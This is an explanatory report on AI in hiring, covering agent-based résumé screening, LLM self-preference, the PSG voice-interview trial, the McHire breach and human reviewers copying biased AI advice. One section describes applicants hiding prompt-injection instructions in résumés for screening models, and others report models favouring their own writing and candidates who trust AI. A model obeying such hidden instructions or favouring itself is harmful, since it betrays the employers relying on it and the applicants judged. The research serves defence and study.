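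The employer's side opens with a fixed message about the job. The applicant's agent answers with evidence from the résumé, and the employer's agent updates its assessment and asks about a requirement it hasn't yet settled. For a payroll post, it might ask about experience with shift workers, and the applicant's agent might point to two years at a bus company. The agents take turns, and neither may start a new topic while a question is unanswered.

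Fixed rules decide when the exchange ends. Both sides start with a score of 0.40. The main condition for a pass is a score of 0.75, though scores that hold at 0.65 or above can also be enough. No application can pass before the third round. If the employer's agent tries to pass an applicant before it has confirmed 80% of the required skills, the software makes it ask another question. The exchange ends without a pass if the employer's side rejects the applicant, the two sides' scores diverge, the discussion stalls or the rounds run out. The limit is normally eight rounds and never more than twelve. Borderline applications took a median of eight model calls.

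The two procedures also combine scores differently. The single call averages them, so scores of 0.95 and 0.60 pass with an average of 0.775. Under the two-agent rules, a high score on one side can't make up for a low one on the other.

### Similar pass rates, different applicants

With two agents, the share of applications that passed rose from 33.3% to 39.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% for Opus 4.7. Who passed changed much more than these totals show. No weak résumés passed under either procedure, so the table omits them.

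| Model and group (200 résumés each) | Passed, single call | Passed, two agents | Lost a pass | Gained a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, strong | 192 | 186 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, borderline | 8 | 50 | 0 | 42 |
| Opus 4.7, strong | 189 | 184 | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7, borderline | 15 | 29 | 5 | 19 |

Opus 4.7 passed only nine more applications with two agents, but 39 decisions changed. Some of these changes were erratic. When Gao and Jiang reran the 21 strong résumés on which the two procedures had disagreed, the procedures gave opposite verdicts every time on only six. For Opus 4.7, those six included changes in both directions. A more lenient cutoff could not produce this pattern, because it would only add passes.

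The difference is clearer among borderline applications. Gao and Jiang ran both procedures three times on the 191 borderline applications that got through the initial check. GPT-5.5 passed them in 4.5% of single-call decisions and 26.2% of two-agent decisions, and Opus 4.7 in 6.5% and 16.1%. The researchers then lowered the single-call cutoff to 0.590 for GPT-5.5 and 0.575 for Opus 4.7, so that they could compare the procedures when each passed a similar number of applications. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed all three single-call runs and 36 passed all three two-agent runs, but only 24 were in both groups. With Opus 4.7, 28 passed all three single-call runs, 20 passed all three two-agent runs, and 12 were in both groups.

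No cutoff on the single call's scores can reproduce the two-agent list, because a cutoff selects everyone above a line in one ranking. Suppose the single call scores applicant A at 0.70 and applicant B at 0.62, and the two agents select B and reject A. Any cutoff low enough to admit B also admits A. Gao and Jiang tried every possible cutoff on the average score. With the best cutoff, only 44% of the applications on either list were on both for GPT-5.5, and only 36% for Opus 4.7. They didn't try separate cutoffs for the employer's and candidate's scores, so another way of using the single call's scores might come closer.

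### Whether the same applicants pass again

Gao and Jiang then checked whether these selections recurred in three new runs. With GPT-5.5, all 24 applications that both procedures had selected passed every new two-agent run, compared with 7 of the 12 that only the two agents had reliably selected. Opus 4.7 showed a similar drop, from 10 of 12 to 4 of 8, but with so few cases it could be chance. The single call showed no drop across both models, as 29 of the 36 shared selections recurred and so did 31 of the 35 that only the single call had reliably made.

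Overall, the two-agent procedure was almost as repeatable as the single call. Of all the applications each had selected three times, 80% recurred in full with two agents and 85% with a single call. Luck is the likelier explanation. Some borderline applications pass three times by chance, and those are less likely to be on the other procedure's list too. Among borderline applications that GPT-5.5 passed at least once, 44% had mixed results with two agents and 26% with a single call, so the applications that only the two agents selected probably include more that passed by luck. Employers usually screen each application only once, so they wouldn't notice that a selection was due to chance.

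As in the earlier experiments, the applicants are invented, so the results can't show which procedure chooses better people. The label "borderline" describes how Gao and Jiang built a résumé, not how well anyone would do the job. GPT-5.5 also wrote the résumés it later judged. The procedures differ in the documents each model sees, the number of calls, the initial check and the decision rules, so something other than the conversation may have changed the results. To find out, researchers would have to give a single model the same number of calls and the same rules.

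### A preference for machine-written text

Applicants can influence a screening model without an agent of their own, because the model may favor their text for how it is written. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs became common. They had each of several models use the rest of each résumé to write a new summary paragraph, and then choose between its own paragraph and the human one.

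The larger models strongly preferred their own paragraphs to human ones. After adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features of the text, the bias was 67% to 82%. This is the difference between two probabilities, so at 82% a model would choose its own paragraph about 91 times in 100 and the human one nine times. The models also chose their own in cases where human raters thought the human paragraph was better. When models compared their own paragraphs with another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own. The apparent self-preference may therefore be partly a preference for the style that LLMs share.

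Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with human-written and machine-written résumés for the same five people competing for four places. Résumés written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to get a place than the human-written ones, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary screening, because the models in the main test saw only the two paragraphs. To measure how much the rest of an application matters, Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, while letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the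 CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, on the CV alone, well-matched candidates scored on average 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones.

A small advantage can still decide whether a candidate near the cutoff gets through. When everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half. In the worst pairing, where the stronger half of the candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 more fell out. All the letters came from LLMs, so the results don't cover people who write their own.

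The evaluators mainly rewarded letters that stayed close to the wording of the job advertisement, but they also favored ones that were easier to read. Pagan and colleagues measured about twenty text features in all, including length and emotional tone. Together, these features explained nearly all the differences between writers, so an employer can check for the problem without knowing which model an applicant used.

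Attempts to correct the preference have partly succeeded. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, the bias fell from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. A majority vote with two much smaller models reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%. That drop alone doesn't show that the vote improved the verdicts, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also have halved the bias while making the verdicts worse.

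### Candidates who are wary of AI

An applicant's opinion of AI can also affect the result. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with 566 real résumés that didn't mention AI. GPT-4o rewrote the introduction of each in four ways. One version expressed confidence in AI, one stressed human judgement and the need to check AI's output, one mentioned AI as an ordinary tool, and one didn't mention it. Seven models then chose between pairs of versions of the same résumé, with each pair shown in both orders. A version's score is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, so +80 means 90 wins and 10 losses in 100 comparisons without ties.

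The evidence is mixed on whether models reward people who trust AI, as the word "nepotism" suggests. Compared with the version that treated AI as an ordinary tool, the trusting version scored +37 with GPT-4o, close to zero with several models and −34 with Gemini 3 Flash. All seven models preferred résumés that mentioned AI to those that didn't, unless the mention was sceptical. GPT-4o had this preference even for chefs and fitness trainers. The sceptical version lost to the trusting one by 42 to 81 points and to the version that left AI out by 6 to 62 points.

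Some of this may be reasonable, since familiarity with AI is useful in many jobs. The effects also shrink when different people compete, so attitude to AI matters mostly when candidates are otherwise closely matched. When Mao and colleagues compared different candidates in the same field, the trusting version led the sceptical one by 7 points or less in six of the seven models and by 19 in Claude 3 Haiku.

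This effect is also hard to remove. Telling GPT-4o to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism changed its result for the trusting version from +37 to −42. Having it score skills, impact and professionalism separately from attitude cut the trusting version's lead over the version without AI from 81 points to 14, but increased the sceptical version's deficit against that same version from 13 points to 63.

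The second half of the study simulates what could happen if such hiring filled a company's board with people who trust AI. Boards of trusting members approved 86.5% of deliberately flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%. GPT-4o played every board member under instructions to hold one of these attitudes, so the result is weak evidence of how real directors would behave.

### Text that only the software reads

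Some applicants hide text in their résumés that software can read but a person looking at the page can't see. The text may be extra keywords or an instruction to the screening model, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model may follow the instruction because it receives the employer's instructions and the résumé as one stretch of text.

For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text was only professional content, such as lists of skills. Their figures imply that about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction. In the dataset that covers the longer period, of the two they used, the share with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to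 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Hiding text in résumés is therefore older than LLM screening, and applicants probably began doing it to fool keyword searches.

Other counts are much higher. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star (2025). In a survey by the recruiting-software company Greenhouse, 41% of US job seekers admitted to using it, Fortune (2025) reported. But Greenhouse found such text in only 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur. The survey counts anyone who has used hidden text even once, though most of that person's résumés may be clean, and its question may have covered more than hidden instructions. The counts of actual résumés are a better guide to how often employers meet the problem, though the gap between 1% and 10%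 remains unexplained.

Defences work best when they compare what the software extracts with what a reader would see. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this, and when the cheaper one flagged a résumé, it was right about 86% of the time. The other flagged applicants had done nothing wrong, and often a template or a converted file had left stray text behind. An employer that automatically rejects flagged résumés will therefore reject some honest people. General-purpose detectors did badly, because hidden keywords look like any other résumé text. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to make the screening model itself more resistant. Together, these defences reduced successful manipulation by only 26.3%, and each alone increased false rejections by more than 10%.

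Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hidden text changed any hiring decision, so these counts do not show how many people got an interview by using it.

### Help for qualified people who write poor résumés

Applicants' use of AI may also correct an old unfairness. A good payroll specialist may write a bad résumé because she is working in a second language or has never learned what recruiters look for. An agent that finds the relevant evidence and presents it clearly would help both her and the employer, who otherwise loses a good candidate over a skill the job doesn't need.

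Whether this works depends on how closely good writing used to track ability. If the two had little to do with each other, help with writing removes a source of error, but if able people tended to write better applications, giving everyone the same help removes useful information. Research supports both possibilities. Xu and colleagues cite work by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. But Pagan and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton in which AI for both employers and applicants led to more applications without better matches. They also cite Galdin and Silbert's study of the job platform Freelancer.com, which found that AI-written applications lost their value as a signal, so high-ability workers were hired 19% less often.

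These findings can all be true, because one applicant with help may gain an advantage over rivals without it, and the advantage disappears when everybody has the same help. The quality of the help also varies. *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* (2026) notes that the benefit of LLM writing can depend on whether the task is within the model's abilities.

The two-agent experiment by Gao and Jiang can't answer the question because it included no qualified person with a badly written résumé. The 42 borderline applications that gained a pass with GPT-5.5 aren't evidence of hidden talent, since their résumés lacked required skills by design, and the same model had written all of them.

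A better test would use real applicants and measure their ability separately, for example by having them correct a faulty pay run. Researchers would then give an agent to a random half of the applicants and compare who passes the screening. If the argument is right, the agent should raise the pass rate much more for able people with poor résumés than for less able people, and the people hired with its help should do as well in the job as other hires. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with an agent for every applicant, because an advantage over people without one would not last once agents became common.

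## Job interviews held by an AI voice agent

Unlike the screening experiments, one large test of job interviews followed real applicants into their jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) compared interviews by human recruiters with interviews by an AI voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation, across about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The agent only gathered information, and human recruiters judged every interview and decided whom to hire. By contrast, the AI agent that staffed a shop interviewed applicants and chose among them.

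### How the agent conducts an interview

The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the call-centre company Teleperformance. PSG fills entry-level jobs at large American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month and require fluent English. Because call-centre staff leave often, PSG recruits constantly, interviews almost every eligible applicant and does most of its screening in the interview.

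Applicants either apply online and take the interview by phone, or walk into a recruitment site. An interview lasts 10 to 20 minutes. Human recruiters and the agent follow the same guide, which covers up to 14 topics, including commuting, night shifts, career goals, earlier jobs and education. Both can adapt their follow-up questions, for instance to ask about a gap in employment.

The agent, which PSG named Anna, starts by telling the applicant that it is an AI and that a human recruiter will review the conversation and make the decision. Each turn then passes through three systems. Speech recognition converts the applicant's words into text, an LLM uses the text to write the next question, and a speech synthesiser reads the question aloud. If an applicant mentions that she left her last job after three months, the LLM can ask why before it moves to the next topic. The systems' delays add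 up, so all three have to work quickly to avoid an awkward pause. If speech recognition transcribes an answer wrongly, the LLM can ask the wrong follow-up question.

The applicant then takes a 30-minute test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviews the recording, the transcript and the test results, rates the interview from 1 to 3, and decides whether the applicant is good enough for an offer. PSG nearly always has more posts to fill, so offering one applicant a job rarely prevents another from getting one.

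### What random assignment makes possible

Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, 67,056 eligible applications arrived. Of these applicants, 40,103 were randomly assigned to the AI agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two. PSG set these unequal shares, which do not bias the comparison.

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, even in unmeasured qualities such as motivation. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, those who picked the AI had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human, so comparing these two groups would mix the effect of the interviewer with differences between the people. To keep the randomly assigned groups comparable, Jabarian and Henkel counted everyone in their assigned group, including people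 who hung up on the agent. Otherwise, the AI group would have contained only applicants who were willing to talk to the agent.

The assignment also changed how applicants were judged. Recruiters who held an interview judged it themselves, while those who judged an AI interview knew the applicant only from the file and knew that an AI had held the interview. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the interviewer and these differences in judging.

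### More offers and more people at work

The August 2025 version of Jabarian and Henkel (2025) gives the counts behind the best-known results. Each percentage in the table is a share of everyone assigned to that interviewer.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.03 points | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 0.99 points | 18% |
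| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 0.80 points | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people who started work and eight more who were still there a month later. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of the three differences, but their size is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for offers, calculated from the counts, runs from about 5 to 16 more per 1,000 applicants, a relative increase of roughly 6% to 18%.

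The 2026 version keeps the figures of 12% for offers and 18% for job starts. According to Zhao and Wei, it raises the figure for one-month retention from 17% to 18%, a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the share of applicants who stayed a month. It also adds data on productivity, which did not differ noticeably between workers from the two groups, though Zhao and Wei point out that these data cover only some of the people hired.

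The retention figure is a percentage of all applicants, so it rises when more of them get jobs and does not show that people hired after an AI interview stayed longer. Of those who started work, about 82% were still employed after a month in both groups (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, reports in *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* a 6% advantage in retention among people who started the job, but in the paper that figure applies to people who accepted an offer.

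The gain came partly from the extra offers and partly from a lower dropout rate between acceptance and the first day of work, when new hires go through checks and training. About 73% of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview started the job, compared with 69% after a human interview, though the experiment did not establish why.

### Crashes, waiting times and costs

The AI system failed in 7% of the agent's interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. The gains in the table are net of these losses, so a more reliable agent might do better.

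AI interviews happened sooner, but decisions took longer. Among people who applied online and eventually started work, the median wait for an interview fell from about 12 hours to 8. The median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, and the whole process went from 19 days to 22. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes of AI interviews. But Jabarian and Henkel measured elapsed days, most of which a file may spend in a queue, and not how long recruiters worked on it.

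They estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. With a set-up cost of $10,000, the cheapest agent would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews and the most expensive one never would. Where wages are high and a human interview costs $6.37, the cheapest agent would pay for itself after 1,972. These are rough estimates, not figures from PSG's accounts, and the formula leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not hold.

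In a survey after the experiment, 61% of PSG's recruiters expected the agent's interviews to be of lower quality. Only 15% expected them to lead to more offers, even though many of the recruiters surveyed had made the additional offers themselves.

### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the agent collects more of the information that recruiters need. They analysed transcripts from 34,109 applications to find which features of human interviews were associated with job offers, then checked whether AI interviews had more of them. The agent covered 6.8 topics on average and the recruiters 5.5. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. AI interviews also had more exchanges, a feature associated with offers in human interviews. Applicants asked the agent fewer questions and gave fewer short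 signals of agreement, and both behaviours were associated with rejection.

The 2026 version calls the agent's advantage "controlled variance". If one recruiter asks about night shifts and another forgets, two equally suitable applicants will end up with different files. PSG had 131 recruiters on these applications. An agent that keeps to the guide removes some of this noise while still adapting its follow-up questions. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a summary of a January 2026 draft, compares the agent with the recruiters on scales where 1 would be a perfect match. The agent scored 0.53 for keeping to the guide's order of topics, and the recruiters scored 0.33. For the similarity of their questions to the guide's, the agent scored 0.59 and the recruiters 0.43.

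This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because only the interviewer was randomly assigned, not the number of topics. Human recruiters often end an interview early when an applicant fails a basic requirement, such as living near enough to the site. A short interview may therefore result from the applicant's weakness rather than cause the rejection. Once Jabarian and Henkel accounted for test scores and other characteristics, the number of topics no longer predicted offers in human interviews, although a complete interview still did.

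Recruiters may also be kinder to applicants they have not spoken to. They rated AI interviews at 2.01 on average and their own at 1.90, and the whole difference came from applicants who got a 2 instead of a 1. An awkward phone call may annoy the person who sat through it more than someone who reads about it later. PSG could test this by asking recruiters to judge interviews their colleagues held.

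Leniency alone would probably have let in weaker applicants, though, and more people should then have dropped out before their first day or left within the month. That did not happen, which favours Jabarian and Henkel's explanation, at least for who turns up and stays for a few weeks.

Recruiters relied less on the AI interviews than on the human ones, which fits less well with the explanation that the AI interviews were more informative. After a human interview, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of an offer nine percentage points higher. After an AI interview, the increase was only four to five points, and recruiters gave more weight to the English test. Perhaps they distrusted the agent, or perhaps they learn things in their own interviews that a transcript doesn't contain.

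AI interviewers do not always draw out better answers than people do. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared text-chat interviews led by people with ones led by an AI. The answers were equally relevant. They were slightly more specific with a human interviewer (3.8 versus 3.6 on a five-point scale), but the difference could be due to chance. The agent's advantage at PSG may therefore come more from busy recruiters being inconsistent than from the agent's skill in asking questions.

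### What the choice of interviewer reveals

Of the applicants who chose between the two interviewers, 78% picked the AI, including 82% of those who had applied online and 69% of those who had come to a recruitment site. Convenience may explain much of this, since the agent could call at any hour, including right after the invitation. The agent also called applicants who had not chosen in time and explained how it worked before asking for their choice. The 78% is therefore weak evidence that people enjoy talking to an AI more.

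Applicants who picked the AI also scored lower on average, with 3.14 out of 6 on the English test and 47.5 out of 100 on the reasoning test, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who picked a human. An employer could therefore treat the choice as information about ability. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi examine the consequences in a companion paper, *Choice as Signal*, which uses data from the same experiment to model how applicants and firms behave. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the results for three situations.

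| Situation | Employer | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The employer ignores the choice | Loses, because it hires more poor matches | Gain, because they pick the interviewer who makes them look better |
| The employer uses the choice and applicants don't know | Gains a lot | Able applicants gain, weaker ones lose |
| The employer uses the choice and applicants know | Gains slightly | Able applicants gain slightly, weaker ones are worse off than under random assignment |

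In the model's simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall result. Chicago Booth suggests that rules to protect weaker applicants might limit how employers use the choice of interviewer, or require employers to assign interviewers arbitrarily.

These gains and losses come from a model, and nobody has yet observed them at an employer that scores applicants on their choice of interviewer. The choice is also a weak signal about any one applicant, because the gap in English was less than a quarter of a level on a six-level scale. Some people choose for reasons unrelated to ability, such as an applicant who picks the agent because she works nights, or a deaf applicant who asks for a human because the agent offers no captions. An employer that used the choice would reward or penalise them for no good reason.

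### How applicants react

PSG's applicants showed little resentment at being interviewed by an AI. They accepted about 92% of offers after an AI interview and 94% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a survey, both groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm, averaging 9.0 and 8.8 out of 10, though applicants found the agent less natural to talk to than a human. About 3% of respondents in the AI group felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6% in the human group, but the human figure is based on only 22 people. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and applicants who had hung up on the agent may have been less inclined to answer.

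In other studies, AI has put jobseekers off. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that about a quarter fewer took part when told that an AI would match them with employers than when told that a human would, or told nothing about it. In Zhao and Wei's survey in China and Pakistan, AI video interviews were associated with a lower sense of transparency and less interest in the job, but the survey had no comparison group with human interviewers. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), three quarters of 1,919 jobseekers reported that an AI had already evaluated them. Those who thought an employer had less right to use AI for such decisions were more inclined to withdraw.

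These results are compatible with the applicants' calm reaction at PSG. An applicant for a call-centre job who gets a conversation within hours, and a promise that a human will decide, may not mind who asks the questions. People who expect software to sort them in secret have more reason to stay away. The length of the interview matters too. *Better Together* (2025) reports that all 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. An employer that requires such an interview may lose good applicants who have other offers.

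### Accents and disability

A voice agent can respond only to the words its speech recognition picks up. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial systems, which got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for White ones. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but gaps remain. Natalie Sheard of the University of Melbourne, whose research the Guardian reported on in 2025, cites one vendor's error rates of under 10% for English speakers in the United States and 12% to 22% for non-native speakers from other countries.

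A recruiter who listens to the recording can correct the transcript, but by then the agent may have asked the wrong follow-up question or moved on too early. Human interviewers also mishear people, and some dislike certain accents. The PSG experiment doesn't show whether the agent or a recruiter does better with accents in other countries, because all its jobs were in the Philippines and required fluent English. An average gain could also hide a loss for applicants the agent understood badly.

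Some disabled applicants may be unable to use an automated interview. Many employers hold asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit their answers online without an interviewer (Avery, Ip and colleagues, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, 2026). In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint over one such interview on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a video interview on the HireVue platform, and later rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment for that job.

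Whatever the outcome of that case, an employer can remedy this kind of barrier simply by offering captions, written questions or a human interviewer to anyone who asks, and by keeping the request from the person who judges the interview. A voice agent may also suit some disabled people better than a recruiter, for example those who need to hear a question several times or can only talk at certain hours.

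### How far the result reaches

The work at PSG suits this kind of interview unusually well, because call-centre employees talk to strangers on the phone in English and applicants do much the same in the interview. A fluent phone call would reveal much less about how accurately the hospital's payroll specialist would run the payroll. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian considers today's voice agents best suited to structured jobs for which employers hire many people.

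The outcomes are also short-term. One month is a meaningful period in an industry where up to 60% of staff leave each year, but it is little guide to who will become a good supervisor. All the data come from one firm, which had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist. Replications at other firms and by other researchers would make the result much more reliable.

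Because recruiters made every decision, the experiment also doesn't show how well a model would rate the interviews. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), nine models gave 4,600 ratings of answers to interview questions on a five-point scale. The ratings were so close together that the scale distinguished between answers about as well as a two-point scale would. The agent at PSG gave recruiters no recommendations, so they couldn't follow them too readily.

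### The McHire data exposure

Interviews by software also leave a large store of personal data with the vendor. McDonald's restaurants recruit through McHire, a site where Olivia, a chatbot from the company Paradox, asks applicants for their contact details and available shifts and directs them to a personality test. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could access the chatbot's records, and they described how in a public report.

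They noticed a login page for Paradox's own staff and tried "123456" as both username and password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. They then applied for a job there and saw that the site fetched their application using a record number a little above 64 million. When they lowered the number, the site sent them a real applicant's record. The server checked that they were logged in but not whether they were allowed to see that record, a common flaw that security specialists call an insecure direct object reference.

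Carroll and Curry could have used this flaw to read names, email addresses, phone numbers, applicants' answers and chat messages. Judging by the record numbers, they could have accessed as many as 64 million records, though one person may have several and many contained no personal details. Paradox counted only seven records that they had viewed, five of them with personal information, and found no sign that anyone else had used the account. None of the records contained Social Security numbers.

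The two researchers reported the problem to both companies on 30 June. The password stopped working within about two hours, and Paradox had fixed the flaw in the record requests by the next day. Paradox acknowledged that nobody had used the test account since 2019 and that it should have shut the account down. It also announced a programme that pays outside researchers to report such flaws.

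## Whether a human reviewer corrects the machine

PSG's recruiters made every hiring decision themselves. In a survey cited in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. Some laws require such review.

Human review here means that a person checks the system's recommendation and can change it before it takes effect. This protects applicants only if the reviewer overrules bad recommendations and accepts good ones, and in experiments, people have failed at both.

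### An experiment with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 adults in the United States choose job applicants with and without AI recommendations. They found the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They did not look for professional recruiters, though 39% of the participants said they had a little experience of hiring or managing people.

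For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four applicants were qualified men, two White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). ChatGPT-4o had written their work histories, and the researchers used the ones that 40 other people had rated most alike in quality. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, so that the researchers could discard answers from participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often the two were White.

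The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI system. Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. The other three vacancies came in random order, one each with a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased simulated AI. The neutral AI recommended one applicant from each group, and the severely biased one recommended both applicants from the same group. To set a realistic level for the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues had three openly available LLMs rank résumés for the same jobs. These models favoured White applicants about three times in four. Some participants saw recommendations with that bias, and others saw an equally strong bias in the opposite direction.

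The table shows how often participants picked two White applicants and one other applicant for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and for low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper.

| The AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favour White applicants about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Favour the other group about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
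| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

People followed the AI's bias in both directions. Under moderate bias, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recommendations. They resisted severe bias slightly, by 9 to 15 percentage points.

Suppose 100 people review the files for one well-paid job, and each picks three applicants to interview. Each group has two applicants, so it has 200 chances of an interview. With no AI, 49 reviewers pick two White applicants and 51 pick one, so White applicants get 149 interviews and the others get 151, about 75% of the chances for each group. A neutral AI leaves these figures unchanged. When the AI recommends only White applicants, 90 reviewers pick two of them. White applicants then get 190 interviews (95%) and the others get 110 (55%). The ratio of these rates is 0.58, far below the four-fifths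 threshold. If every reviewer had accepted both recommendations and added one qualified applicant from the other group, the ratio would have been 0.50, so the reviewers' judgement did very little to correct the bias. The moderate bias gives a ratio of 0.71, which is also below the threshold.

The applicants were about equally qualified, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI's suggestion to pick a clearly worse one. But applicants near a cutoff are often about equally good, and a biased suggestion can then decide who gets an interview. The participants had no money or reputation at stake, but the researchers had discarded the 15% of answers in which someone picked the unqualified applicant, so the figures describe fairly attentive reviewers.

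Wilson and colleagues also examined whether taking an implicit association test might make people more independent of the AI. The test, which employers often use in bias training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Some participants, chosen at random, took it before the screening, and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to favour applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but this is only a trend, because no single comparison was statistically significant. The shift also didn't clearly depend on the AI's recommendations, so the test may have changed people's choices in general without helping them resist the AI.

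A low opinion of the AI protected participants from only some of its biases. Those who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by just 4% on average when a severe bias matched a common stereotype, such as favouring White applicants for well-paid jobs, but by 49% when the bias went against the stereotype. Perhaps they noticed only the familiar kind of bias. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

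### What recruiters hand over before they decide

In an experiment, participants get a finished list of applicants and a recommendation, but recruiters at work also use AI to write the criteria and summarise the evidence. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals, all of whom used generative AI in hiring. The interviews took place between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each.

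Recruiters start using AI when they define the job. One recruitment director's team has Google's Gemini transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager and turn it into interview questions and scoring rubrics, which he said need little further work. To find candidates, recruiters ask ChatGPT for search terms, or have a tool build a profile of the ideal candidate from people they have already spoken to. In screening, one recruiter has ChatGPT estimate the percentage match between a résumé and the job description. Another lets an in-house tool filter out applicants and sees no need to check whom it removes. In interviews, AI suggests questions, takes notes and summarises the answers. One recruiter puts these summaries in the file for the hiring manager and says that people very rarely go back to the transcript. None of the tools that Surati and colleagues examined made the final offer.

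Most of the recruiters felt fully in control. One senior recruiter's AI agent approves 15% of applicants, and she moves them to the next stage "almost blindly". She still feels in control because she is responsible for the result and the agent follows her instructions. But being responsible for a choice is different from controlling it, and here the agent has made the choice. Other recruiters do choose between candidates themselves, but software has filtered the pool, drafted the criteria and written the summaries they use. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" for this reason.

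In one case, a team used an AI-written rubric without checking it. The seventh item assessed something it should not have, so the candidates' rankings were wrong. A reviewer who compared each score with the rubric would have missed the mistake, because it was in the rubric itself.

The study relies on 22 participants describing their work from memory, and the researchers messaged 560 people to find most of them. Nobody compared the AI's rubrics with ones the recruiters would have written, or counted how many hiring decisions changed. AI's influence at these early stages is therefore plausible but unmeasured, and some of it may be good. One chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well in a take-home test.

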